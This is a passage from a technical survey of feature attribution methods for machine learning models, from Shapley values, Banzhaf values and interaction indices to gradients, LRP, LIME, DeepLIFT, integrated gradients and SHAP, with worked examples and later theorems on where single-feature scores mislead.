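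- **Dummy:** a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount. A player who never adds anything gets 0.

Shapley's original list had only three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Shapley value* states his efficiency axiom for any group whose members alone determine every coalition's payoff. If a player who contributes nothing is added to such a group, the larger group also meets this condition and has the same total payoff, so the new player's share must be 0.

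Linearity is convenient for machine learning because if a model averages the predictions of two networks, its attributions are the averages of theirs. The dummy axiom applies to the value function, not to the model itself, so a feature that the model ignores can still have a nonzero Shapley value. This happens with the two correlated features from the first section, again at the point (1, 1), if the model returns x1 and ignores x2. The conditional value function gives x2 alone a value of 0.5, because x2 carries information about x1. The Shapley value of x2 is then 0.25.

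The uniqueness proof relies on unanimity games. The unanimity game for a group T assigns the value 1 to any coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to every other coalition. The axioms leave only one way to divide the total value of 1 among the players. Players outside T never add anything, so they get 0. The members of T are interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1, so each gets 1/t, where t is the number of players in T.

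Shapley showed that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with exactly one set of weights. By linearity, a player's share in the whole game is the weighted sum of their shares in the unanimity games. This leaves at most one rule that satisfies the axioms, and the average over orders satisfies them. Efficiency, for example, holds because the amounts that players add in any one order sum to the full payoff.

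### Harsanyi's dividends

In 1959, John Harsanyi interpreted the weights in this sum as dividends that each group pays to its members. The dividend of a group T is what remains of its payoff after subtracting the dividends of all its smaller subgroups:

a(T) = v(T) − Σ over S ⊊ T of a(S)

Written out in terms of payoffs, this is the discrete derivative of T with nothing else present. (For a model, the empty set's dividend is the baseline output, which nobody receives.) The dividends of any coalition and all its subgroups add up to the coalition's payoff. The Shapley value divides each group's dividend equally among the members:

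φ_i = Σ over T containing i of a(T)/t

This formula shows how single-feature scores include a share of each interaction. A feature's score is its own dividend, plus half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of the dividend of every triple it belongs to, and so on.

In the glove game, Ann and Bob have a dividend of 1, and so do Ann and Carl. The trio's dividend is −1, because a second right glove adds nothing once there is a pair. Ann gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as before. For "not good" the division is as follows:

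| Group | Dividend | Credit to "not" | Credit to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | 0 | |
| "good" | +2 | | +2 |
| "not" and "good" | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The score of 0 for "good" doesn't show the two credits that cancel to produce it, and the scores for longer inputs leave out much more. A ten-word input has 1,023 dividends but only ten Shapley values, so infinitely many different models produce the same scores.

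Dividing dividends equally also means that the same interaction gives each member less credit when it involves a larger group. Another of Shapley's 1967 examples has a landlord who owns a field and peasants who work it. Suppose there are four peasants, and the full crop is worth 4. The landlord's value depends on how many workers the crop requires:

| Production | Landlord's value | Each peasant's value |
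|---|---|---|
| One peasant can produce the whole crop | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Each peasant produces a quarter of it | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| There is no crop unless all four work | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In all three cases, the crop would be zero without the landlord. A feature can therefore be indispensable to a model and still have a low Shapley value, if it shares the credit with several other indispensable features.

The equal split follows from symmetry and linearity together. "Not" and "good" are not symmetric in the full game, because only "good" has an effect by itself. Linearity lets the game be treated as a sum of unanimity games, and the words are symmetric in the one that is nonzero only when both are present. Other splits are possible. According to Dehez, Shapley already considered treating symmetric players differently in 1953, and later researchers studied the set of all allocations that can result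 from dividing the dividends. Assigning the whole −4 to "not" gives −4 for "not" and +2 for "good", which also add up to −2. Many readers would find these scores more natural, but they require deciding in advance that "not" modifies "good". The model's four outputs give no basis for that decision, because the −4 is equally a change in the effect of either word.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, which takes its name from the author of a 1965 law-review article on weighted voting, gives all coalitions of the other players the same weight:

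β_i = (1 / 2^(n − 1)) · Σ over T ⊆ N∖i of [v(T ∪ i) − v(T)]

The Banzhaf value is the average amount that player i adds if each other player decides whether to join by flipping a fair coin. With 21 features, adding a feature to an empty input has a weight of 1/21 in the Shapley value but only 1/1,048,576 in the Banzhaf value. Most of the Banzhaf value's weight falls on coalitions with about half the other features, because these are the most numerous.

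The Banzhaf value gives each member of a group T of t players a(T)/2^(t − 1), where a(T) is the group's dividend. For pairs this is half the dividend, as in the Shapley value, so the scores for "not good" are again −2 and 0. For triples it is a quarter, so the three members together get only three quarters of the dividend. Ann's Banzhaf value is 3/4, and Bob's and Carl's are 1/4 each. These add up to 1.25 dollars when there is only one dollar to share, so the Banzhaf value violates efficiency.

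In exchange, the Banzhaf value keeps two players' total the same when they merge into one, which the Shapley value does not always do. Suppose Bob and Carl merge into one player who owns both right gloves. The new player and Ann then need each other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, whereas Bob and Carl had only 1/3 between them before the merger. Their Banzhaf values add up to 1/2 before the merger, and the new player's is also 1/2. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, call this property 2-efficiency and prove that only the Banzhaf value satisfies the four axioms when 2-efficiency replaces efficiency. The property is relevant to language models, which often split a word into several pieces. If there are two pieces, the word's total Shapley value can depend on whether they count as one feature or two, but its total Banzhaf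 value does not.

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced a function that connects the two values. Let each player i join independently with probability x_i, and let g be the expected payoff. For "not good" this is

g = 2·x_good − 4·x_not·x_good

The slope of g with respect to x_good is 2 − 4·x_not, so it falls from +2 when "not" is certain to be absent to −2 when it is certain to be present. Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value* that the Banzhaf value is the slope where all the probabilities are 1/2. The Shapley value is the average slope as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. Both values are 0 for "good". In general, they can differ only if some group of three or more has a nonzero dividend.

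### Who proposed the first interaction index?

A Shapley value measures a player's average contribution but does not explain where that contribution comes from. An interaction index measures how much players gain or lose by cooperating. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, trace the first interaction index for pairs of players to the fifth section of Owen's 1972 paper. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to groups of any size. Grabisch and Roubens, who wanted to measure these gains and losses, still wrote in 1999 that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction. Until the mid-2000s, researchers used the index mainly to study decisions based on several criteria, where two criteria may overlap or reinforce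 each other.

Owen's index averages a pair's discrete derivative over all the contexts that the other players can form:

I(ij) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖{i, j} of [t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δ_ij(T)

The weights again come from random orders. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that one can treat i and j as a single player, let everyone arrive in a random order, and compute the discrete derivative with the players who arrived earlier present. For Bob and Carl, the derivative is 0 if Ann is absent and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if she is present, since one right glove makes the other redundant. Each case has weight 1/2, so their index is −1/2. For Ann and Bob, the index is +1/2, because they complement each other unless Carl is already there.

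### An index for groups of any size

The Shapley interaction index that Grabisch and Roubens axiomatised applies the same averaging to a group S of s players:

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of [t!(n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S(T)

For a single player this is the Shapley value, and for a pair it is Owen's index. Grabisch and Roubens first carry over linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, which now also requires that a dummy player has no interaction with anyone. These three conditions imply that the index must be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of S, T and N. They do not determine the weights. To do this, Grabisch and Roubens add a recursive axiom:

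I(S) = I(S∖j, with j always present) − I(S∖j, with j absent)

The interaction between i and j is thus the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is absent. For "good" and "not" this is −2 − 2 = −4. Once the values of single players are fixed, the axiom determines the index for pairs, then for triples, and so on. Starting from the Banzhaf value instead gives the Banzhaf interaction index, in which every context has the same weight, 1/2^(n − s).

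Grabisch and Roubens also give a version of the axiom in which the value of a merged pair, i and j, must equal the value of i without j, plus the value of j without i, plus their interaction. In the example, this gives −2 = 0 + 2 − 4. They prove that this version is equivalent to the first, given the other three axioms.

The recursive axiom is harder to defend than Shapley's original axioms. Fujimoto and colleagues call it technical and "tailor-made". They derive the same index from a condition on partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute nothing until all of them are present. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that the axiom serves only to make the index unique. Marichal and Roubens, in *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, propose another index that equals the Shapley value for single players but weights the contexts differently.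 It gives Bob and Carl −2/3 instead of −1/2. A pair's score therefore depends on the choice of index as well as on the model and the baseline.

Dividends make it easier to see what the Shapley interaction index contains:

I(S) = Σ over T containing all of S of a(T) / (t − s + 1)

A pair's index is its own dividend, plus half the dividend of every triple that contains it, a third of the dividend of every group of four, and so on. Larger interactions therefore affect the scores of pairs, just as pairs affect the scores of single features, and their effects can cancel in the same way. Suppose a sentiment model gives +1 to "well done", −1 to "well done" followed by an eye-rolling emoji, and 0 to every other combination of these three features. The discrete derivative of "well" and "done" is +1 without the emoji and −1 with it, so the pair's index is 0. An index of 0 therefore does not prove that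 two features act independently. In this example, the triple's index of −2 reveals the interaction.

### Why the values do not sum to the payoff

The Shapley interaction index violates efficiency once it includes groups of two or more players. Tsai and colleagues point out that the single players' values already add up to the whole payoff, so the values of all larger groups would have to sum to zero, which they generally do not. For "not good", the two words score −2 and 0 and the pair scores −4, for a sum of −6, while the model's output is −2. The index counts the interaction twice, half in each word's score and again in full as the pair's score. It counts a triple's dividend three and a half times: once across the single scores, one and a half times across the three pairs, and once in the triple's own score.

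Grabisch and Roubens describe the index as another representation of the game, from which one can recover the payoff of every coalition. They did not intend it as a division of the payoff. The index can show how a model combines its features, but presenting all its values as contributions to a prediction counts interactions more than once. With only two features, this is easy to correct. Subtracting half of the −4 from each word's score restores the main effects of 0 and +2, which add up to −2 together with the interaction. With more features, there are several ways to make the correction, which led to competing indices from 2018 onwards.

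## Neural networks, 2010 to 2017: one score per feature

Around 2010, machine learning researchers began to look for ways to explain single predictions. Most existing tools ranked features by their importance over a whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wrote in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) that decision trees were the only classifiers that could explain individual cases. By 2017, researchers had half a dozen ways to explain the output of a neural network. Nearly all of them produced one number per feature, usually shown in a bar chart or as a heat map over an image.

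### Gradients and occlusion

Baehrens and colleagues proposed using the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂x_i, to explain predictions. Each slope is how fast the predicted probability rises as one feature increases slightly and the others stay the same. They tried this on a classifier that uses counts of 142 molecular substructures to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. When they ranked the substructures by average slope over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten known to cause mutations came near the top. The five known to have a protective effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142.

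One result was an interaction between epoxides, a type of chemical group, and steroids. Epoxides raised the predicted risk in most compounds, but in steroids their slopes were just below zero. Chemists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect. A single steroid would not have revealed the interaction, because an irrelevant feature also has a slope near zero. Baehrens and colleagues found it only by comparing many compounds.

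Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradients to image networks. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A network is not linear, but close to a given image I0 its score for a class is approximately

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I0

Their saliency map shows the largest absolute value of w across the three colour channels at each pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all these slopes in one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, although they had not trained the network on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, whose system had learned from marked locations.

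A slope shows how the output would change, but not how much a feature has contributed to it. Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives a contribution:

gradient times input = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

These scores add up to the output for a linear model without a constant, but they may not for other models. For example, f = x1·x2² has an output of 18 at the point (2, 3). The slopes there are x2² = 9 and 2·x1·x2 = 12, and multiplying each by its input gives scores of 18 and 36. Their sum is three times the output because the function multiplies three factors (x1, x2 and x2 again) and the method counts the whole product once for each factor.

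Gradients can also miss a feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed this and suggested second derivatives as a partial remedy, but these are also zero where the function is flat.

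In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus covered part of an image and measured how the output changed. This method, called occlusion, doesn't use gradients. Like removing each word from "not good", it can count an interaction more than once. When x1·x2² equals 18, replacing either feature with zero lowers the output by 18, so both score 18. Occlusion can also miss features. If either of two patches is enough for the prediction, covering just one changes nothing, so both score zero.

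### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that the slope at a point has no direct relation to the output there. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), divides up the output itself. It starts with the final score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron k has relevance R_k, the share that goes to an earlier neuron i is

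R_(i←k) = R_k · a_i·w_ik / z_k

where a_i is the earlier neuron's activation, w_ik is the weight of the connection and z_k is the total input to neuron k. Each neuron adds up the shares it receives, then passes the total further back, until the relevance reaches the pixels. Apart from what goes to the bias (the constant in each neuron's input), the total stays the same in every layer.

If z_k is close to zero, the shares can become very large. One version of the rule adds a small constant ε to the size of the denominator, which loses a little relevance. Another divides positive and negative contributions separately and lets the user choose how to weight them.

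The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) shows how LRP handles an interaction. With two on/off features, it returns 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, so its whole output comes from their interaction. When both are on, z_k is 1, and LRP assigns a relevance of 1 to each feature and −1 to the bias. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's relevance to be divided equally between the features, which would leave each with 0.5.

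Scores can add up to the model's output without explaining it sensibly. Suppose a linear model adds +3 for one feature and −1 for another, giving an output of 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of these terms gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The sum is right, but the second feature now appears to support the prediction. Bach and colleagues use a similar example to show that many rules preserve the total. They define LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms can meet.

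Heat maps showed the results, with warm colours for evidence for a class and blue for evidence against it. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the same method to text, again giving each input variable one number.

### LIME: a linear model around one prediction

LRP needs access to a model's layers. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, only needs to run the model, so it works with any classifier. The procedure is:

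1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of copies of the input with random parts missing, and run the model on each.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K parts, so that the weighted sum of squared errors is as small as possible.

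The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

For x1·x2² at (2, 3), there are only four possible copies, with outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 18. Suppose the weights are 1 for the full input, 1/2 for each copy with one feature missing, and 1/4 for the copy with neither. The best linear fit, with a constant term, is then

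−8 + 12·z1 + 12·z2

where z1 and z2 are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. This predicts 16 for the full input, 4 when one feature is missing and −8 when both are. The scores also depend on σ. With equal weights they are 9 each, and as the weight concentrates on the full input they approach 18 each, the same as for occlusion.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear fit may be unfaithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the prediction. They suggested measuring how well the linear fit matches the model and using the result to choose between kinds of explanation, but left this for future work.

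The first test of LIME used models that relied on at most ten features for any prediction, so the correct features were known. LIME found more than 90 percent of them. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change the prediction. The test measured whether the explanation included the right features, but not whether it showed how the model combined them.

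Another test used a deliberately bad classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether the picture contained snow. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The experiment also suited LIME, because a single feature was enough to reveal the fault.

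### DeepLIFT: differences from a reference

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle flat regions without running the model thousands of times. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the method, which compares every neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. The user chooses the reference. For a neuron with a nonlinear function such as ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the slope with a ratio:

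multiplier = change in the neuron's output / change in its total input

DeepLIFT then combines the multipliers in one backward pass, much as backpropagation combines slopes. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), where x' is the reference. In the flat example, the output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, so x gets a score of 1. For the neuron that needs both features, the total input rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and each feature gets a score of 0.5.

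The Rescale rule can miss a feature's role when a neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. The smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), can be computed as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). For the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), the ReLU's input falls from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0. The Rescale rule therefore assigns the whole output of 1 to x1 and nothing to x2.

A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the +1 from x1 and the −3 from x2 separately and averages their effects over the two orders of adding them. If the +1 comes first, the ReLU's output rises to 1, then returns to 0 when the −3 is added. If the −3 comes first, the output stays at 0 throughout. The average contributions to the ReLU are therefore +0.5 from x1 and −0.5 from x2. Since the network subtracts the ReLU's output from x1, the final scores are 0.5 for each feature. This averaging over orders is the idea behind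 the Shapley value, applied within a single neuron.

Sundararajan and colleagues found another weakness. DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. Their example uses these functions:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), both networks return 1. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives the two inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The scores can therefore depend on details of the network that have no effect on its predictions.

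### Integrated gradients

Gradients do not have this problem, because they depend only on the function that a network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues combined them with a baseline. Their method, integrated gradients, moves the input in a straight line from the baseline x' to its actual value x, and averages the slopes along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α·(x − x')) dα

For an image with a black baseline, this means gradually brightening the picture and computing the gradient at each step. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x'). Using 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the exact integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

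At the point (2α, 3α) on the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slopes of x1·x2² with respect to x1 and x2 are 9α² and 12α². The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average slopes are 3 and 4. Multiplying them by the inputs, 2 and 3, gives scores of 6 and 12, which add up to the output of 18.

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify the method because they found it hard to test explanations by experiment. If removing the highest-scoring pixels hardly changes the output, the scores may be wrong, or the model may be responding unusually to the damaged image. They required a method to satisfy efficiency, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom, as the Shapley value does, and to give the same scores for networks that compute the same function. A 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman shows that only methods based on paths from the baseline to the input meet these conditions.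 Among methods that use a single path, only the one that follows a straight line always gives equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values.

This uniqueness result does not hold if a method may average over several paths. The Shapley value averages over the paths that change one feature at a time, in every possible order. With x1·x2², if x1 changes first, the output stays at zero until x2 changes, so x2 gets all 18. In the other order x1 gets all 18, so each gets 9 on average. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), integrated gradients give 1 and 0, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

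Robert Aumann and Shapley had already published the formula for integrated gradients in 1974, as a way to share costs. The formula is closely related to Owen's result that the Shapley value is the average slope of a game's expected payoff as all the players' probabilities of joining rise together. Integrated gradients average the slopes of the model itself as all the features move together. The two methods agree if every term in the model contains each feature at most to the first power, as x1·x2 does but x2² does not.

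### From the Shapley value to SHAP

Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko began applying the idea to classifiers in 2008, before most of these methods existed. Baehrens and colleagues noted that varying one input at a time cannot measure interactions. They described Štrumbelj and Kononenko's proposal, which was to compare predictions for every subset of features, as a framework for considering interactions. The approach used all the subsets, but it also came to produce one score per feature. According to Sarpong and Commey, the scores in the 2014 version add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's expected output.

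Since d features have 2^d subsets, Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the scores by sampling. A simple way is to average over a random sample of the possible feature orders instead of all of them.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee cited this work in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), along with a 2001 application of game theory to regression. The full version of their argument came a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley Additive Explanations, and defined a class of explanations with the form

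g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + ... + φd·zd

where each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT all fit this form. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction, and a missing feature must get zero. The third condition, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every subset as before.

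The theorem applies only after one has chosen to give each feature a single number. For x1·x2², the resulting explanation is 9·z1 + 9·z2, which is correct when both features are present and when both are absent. When only one is present, the explanation gives 9, but the model returns 0. No two numbers could match all four outputs, because the explanation has no term for the interaction.

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP for any model, uses LIME's regression with different weights. A subset of s features out of d gets the weight

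π(s) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, so the fit must match the model exactly on those two. With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP thus gives the most weight to inputs that are almost empty or almost complete, whereas LIME favours only those that are almost complete.

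For x1·x2², the exact match on the empty and full subsets sets the constant to 0 and requires the two scores to add up to 18. The model returns 0 for each feature alone, so the regression minimizes φ1² + φ2², which gives each feature a score of 9. Using every subset gives the exact Shapley values, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample.

Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP is faster for neural networks. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), it averages DeepLIFT scores over many references to approximate the Shapley values.

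### Conditioning or intervening

The SHAP theorem also leaves open what the model should do with absent features. There are two main choices:

Intervening: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Conditioning: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

These are the marginal and conditional value functions from the first section. As the previous section showed, conditioning can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income but ignores their postcode. An engineer debugging the model would probably want the postcode to score zero, as it does with intervention. Conditioning is more useful to someone who wants to know what the postcode reveals about the likely prediction.

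The choice can reverse the sign of an interaction without changing the single-feature scores. Suppose two on/off features are always equal in the data and are on half the time. The model returns their product, and both features are on in the case being explained.

| Features present | Intervening | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

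Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.25 in both columns, but the discrete derivative of the pair is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 with intervention and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 with conditioning. It is positive with intervention because both features must be on, and negative with conditioning because knowing either feature reveals the other, which makes the other redundant.

Researchers still disagree about whether it is better to intervene or to condition. As Sarpong and Commey recount, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend intervening for almost all purposes, because conditioning confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditioning for risk management, because intervening runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. Sundararajan and Najmi identified four versions of the Shapley value for explaining models, which give different answers even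 in simple examples. KernelSHAP intervenes by default. Sarpong and Commey advise anyone reporting Shapley values to state which version they used.

### How the methods divide one interaction

The scores for x1·x2² at (2, 3), with a baseline of zero, are as follows:

| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 18 | 36 | 54 |
| Occlusion | 18 | 18 | 36 |
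| LIME, with the weights used above | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 9 | 9 | 18 |

LRP and DeepLIFT are not in the table because their scores depend on how a network computes the function. Unlike the methods in the first three rows, integrated gradients and the Shapley value require the scores to add up to the change in output, so these two disagree with each other for another reason.

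On an additive model, the two methods give the same scores if they use the same baseline. The model's slope with respect to x_i depends only on x_i, so integrating it from x'_i to x_i gives f_i(x_i) − f_i(x'_i). Adding the feature to any subset changes the output by this same amount, so it is also the feature's Shapley value. In x1·x2², neither feature has a main effect relative to the zero baseline, so the whole 18 is the interaction, and the two methods differ only in how they split it.

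Either split can be justified. Anywhere along the straight line, raising x2 by 1 percent increases the output about twice as much as raising x1 by 1 percent, so integrated gradients give x2 twice the credit. The Shapley value depends only on the output with each feature present or absent, and the output is zero if either is absent, so the two features get equal credit. Integrated gradients also depend on how the data represent a feature. If the second column contained x2² instead of x2, the function would be a simple product and both integrated gradients scores would be 9, although the predictions and the Shapley values would stay the same.

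### Why one score per feature became standard

Scoring single features was practical because it avoided the very long lists that scoring pairs produces. In an image, one score per pixel forms a picture of the same shape as the original, so a reader can compare the two at a glance. There is no equally obvious way to draw millions of pairs. Backpropagation also computes the slopes for all the features at once, so gradient-based methods need little computation even for large inputs.

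Ribeiro and colleagues argued that an explanation must be short enough for its reader, since nobody could follow hundreds or thousands of contributing features. They tested short explanations by asking people with no expertise in machine learning to compare two classifiers that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was 94.0 percent accurate on the original test data but only 57.3 percent on web pages from elsewhere. The other was 88.6 percent accurate on the test data and 69.0 percent on the web pages. Participants saw at most six documents with six highlighted words each, and most could tell which classifier would work better in the real world, even though it had the lower test accuracy.

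The uniqueness theorems made the choice seem less arbitrary, but they applied only to explanations that give each feature a single score. Sundararajan and colleagues defined an attribution as a list with one contribution per feature, and Lundberg and Lee's class of explanations has the same restriction. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had "not addressed the interactions between the input features".

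Some researchers were already measuring the influence of several inputs together, for example with Quantitative Input Influence, a 2016 framework for making automated decisions more transparent. But the tools that became popular scored features one at a time.

### Which methods are still in use

Sarpong and Commey classify these methods by the mathematical object each one works with. Their 2026 taxonomy draws on literature searches that ended in April 2025.

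| Family | Methods from this period | Computation for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and backpropagation | Saliency, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT | One forward and one backward pass |
| Path-based | Integrated gradients | One gradient for each step along the path |
| Perturbation | Occlusion, LIME | One model run for each altered input |
| Shapley | KernelSHAP | At least one model run for each sampled subset |

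Most of the methods remain in use. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend KernelSHAP, LIME and TreeSHAP, a later algorithm that computes exact Shapley values for tree models without listing every subset. For images, they recommend integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, among others. Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using the network's last convolutional layer. For text classifiers, they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a version of LRP adapted to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They do not recommend plain saliency or gradient times input for any kind of data.

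Sarpong and Commey recommend no method for large language models and call attribution for them largely an open problem. Gradients take a lot of computation at that scale, and it is unclear whether the features should be pieces of words, whole words, longer passages or documents. Sarpong and Commey think the main difficulty with text in general is that scores for separate words don't capture how a sentence's meaning depends on the combination of words.

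## What single scores miss: results from 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers found several ways single-feature scores can mislead. Interactions cause some of these failures. Others occur even in models without interactions, so scoring pairs or larger groups of features would not prevent them.

### When single scores are exact

For additive models, single-feature scores leave nothing out, because each feature's Shapley value is its main effect. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved a recovery theorem that extends this to interactions. It shows that three indices that score groups of up to n features all recover the terms of any additive model of order n, and that they give the same scores for such a model.

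It holds because each term of a model adds only to the dividends of groups made up of its own features. For example, the presence of x3 makes no difference to a term g(x1, x2), so that term adds nothing to the dividend of any group that includes x3. If no term involves more than n features, every group of more than n features therefore has a dividend of zero. An index of order n only needs to share out the dividends of these larger groups. Since they are all zero, each group's score is its own dividend.

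This argument requires absent features to vary independently of the present ones, as they do under the marginal value function. Under the conditional value function, the theorem holds only if the features themselves are independent.

Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result by training an additive model on a travel dataset and explaining it with KernelSHAP. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

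A model that is not additive can have the same single-feature scores as a very different model. For example, at the point (3, 2, 5) with a baseline of zero, x1·x2 + x3 has Shapley values of 3, 3 and 5. The additive model x1 + 1.5·x2 + x3 has the same Shapley values and the same output of 11. But removing x2 lowers the first model's output to 5 and the second model's to 8. Subtracting x2's score of 3 from 11 therefore gives the correct output only for the second model. An index of order 2 distinguishes the models by giving the pair x1 and x2 a score of 6 in the first and 0 in the second.

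The same problem shows up when an analyst plots one feature's scores across many people. Bordt and von Luxburg did this for age, using a classifier that predicts income from the most similar people in the data. People of the same age got different scores because each score also contained shares of interactions with their other features. The scatter shrank as the index included larger groups of features, and it disappeared when every group had its own score.

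### Same score, opposite behaviour

Even an exactly recovered term gives only the height of a curve at one point, relative to the baseline, and not whether the curve is rising or falling there. Someone whose loan application has failed may want to know that direction, to see whether a slightly higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from a large family of methods can be no better than guessing for such questions.

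They treat the question as a hypothesis test. The user chooses a feature, a distance δ and two possible behaviours, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases within δ of its current value. The user must then decide which behaviour the model has from the attribution alone. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are measured in the worst case among all the models that fit the hypothesis. The two add up to 1 for a user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis at a fixed rate. For example, a rate of 30 percent gives a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3.

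The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and the Shapley value. Complete methods satisfy efficiency. Linear here means that in an additive model, each feature gets the same score that its own function would get alone. For any such method, and any way of turning scores into a decision, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1.

The proof makes two assumptions:

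1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values more than δ away.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with a function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLUs meet this condition if they are reasonably large.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Every complete method then gives the feature the score f(1) − f(0). The three models below are linear between the listed points.

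| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Score | Direction at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 | Rising |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | +1 | Falling |
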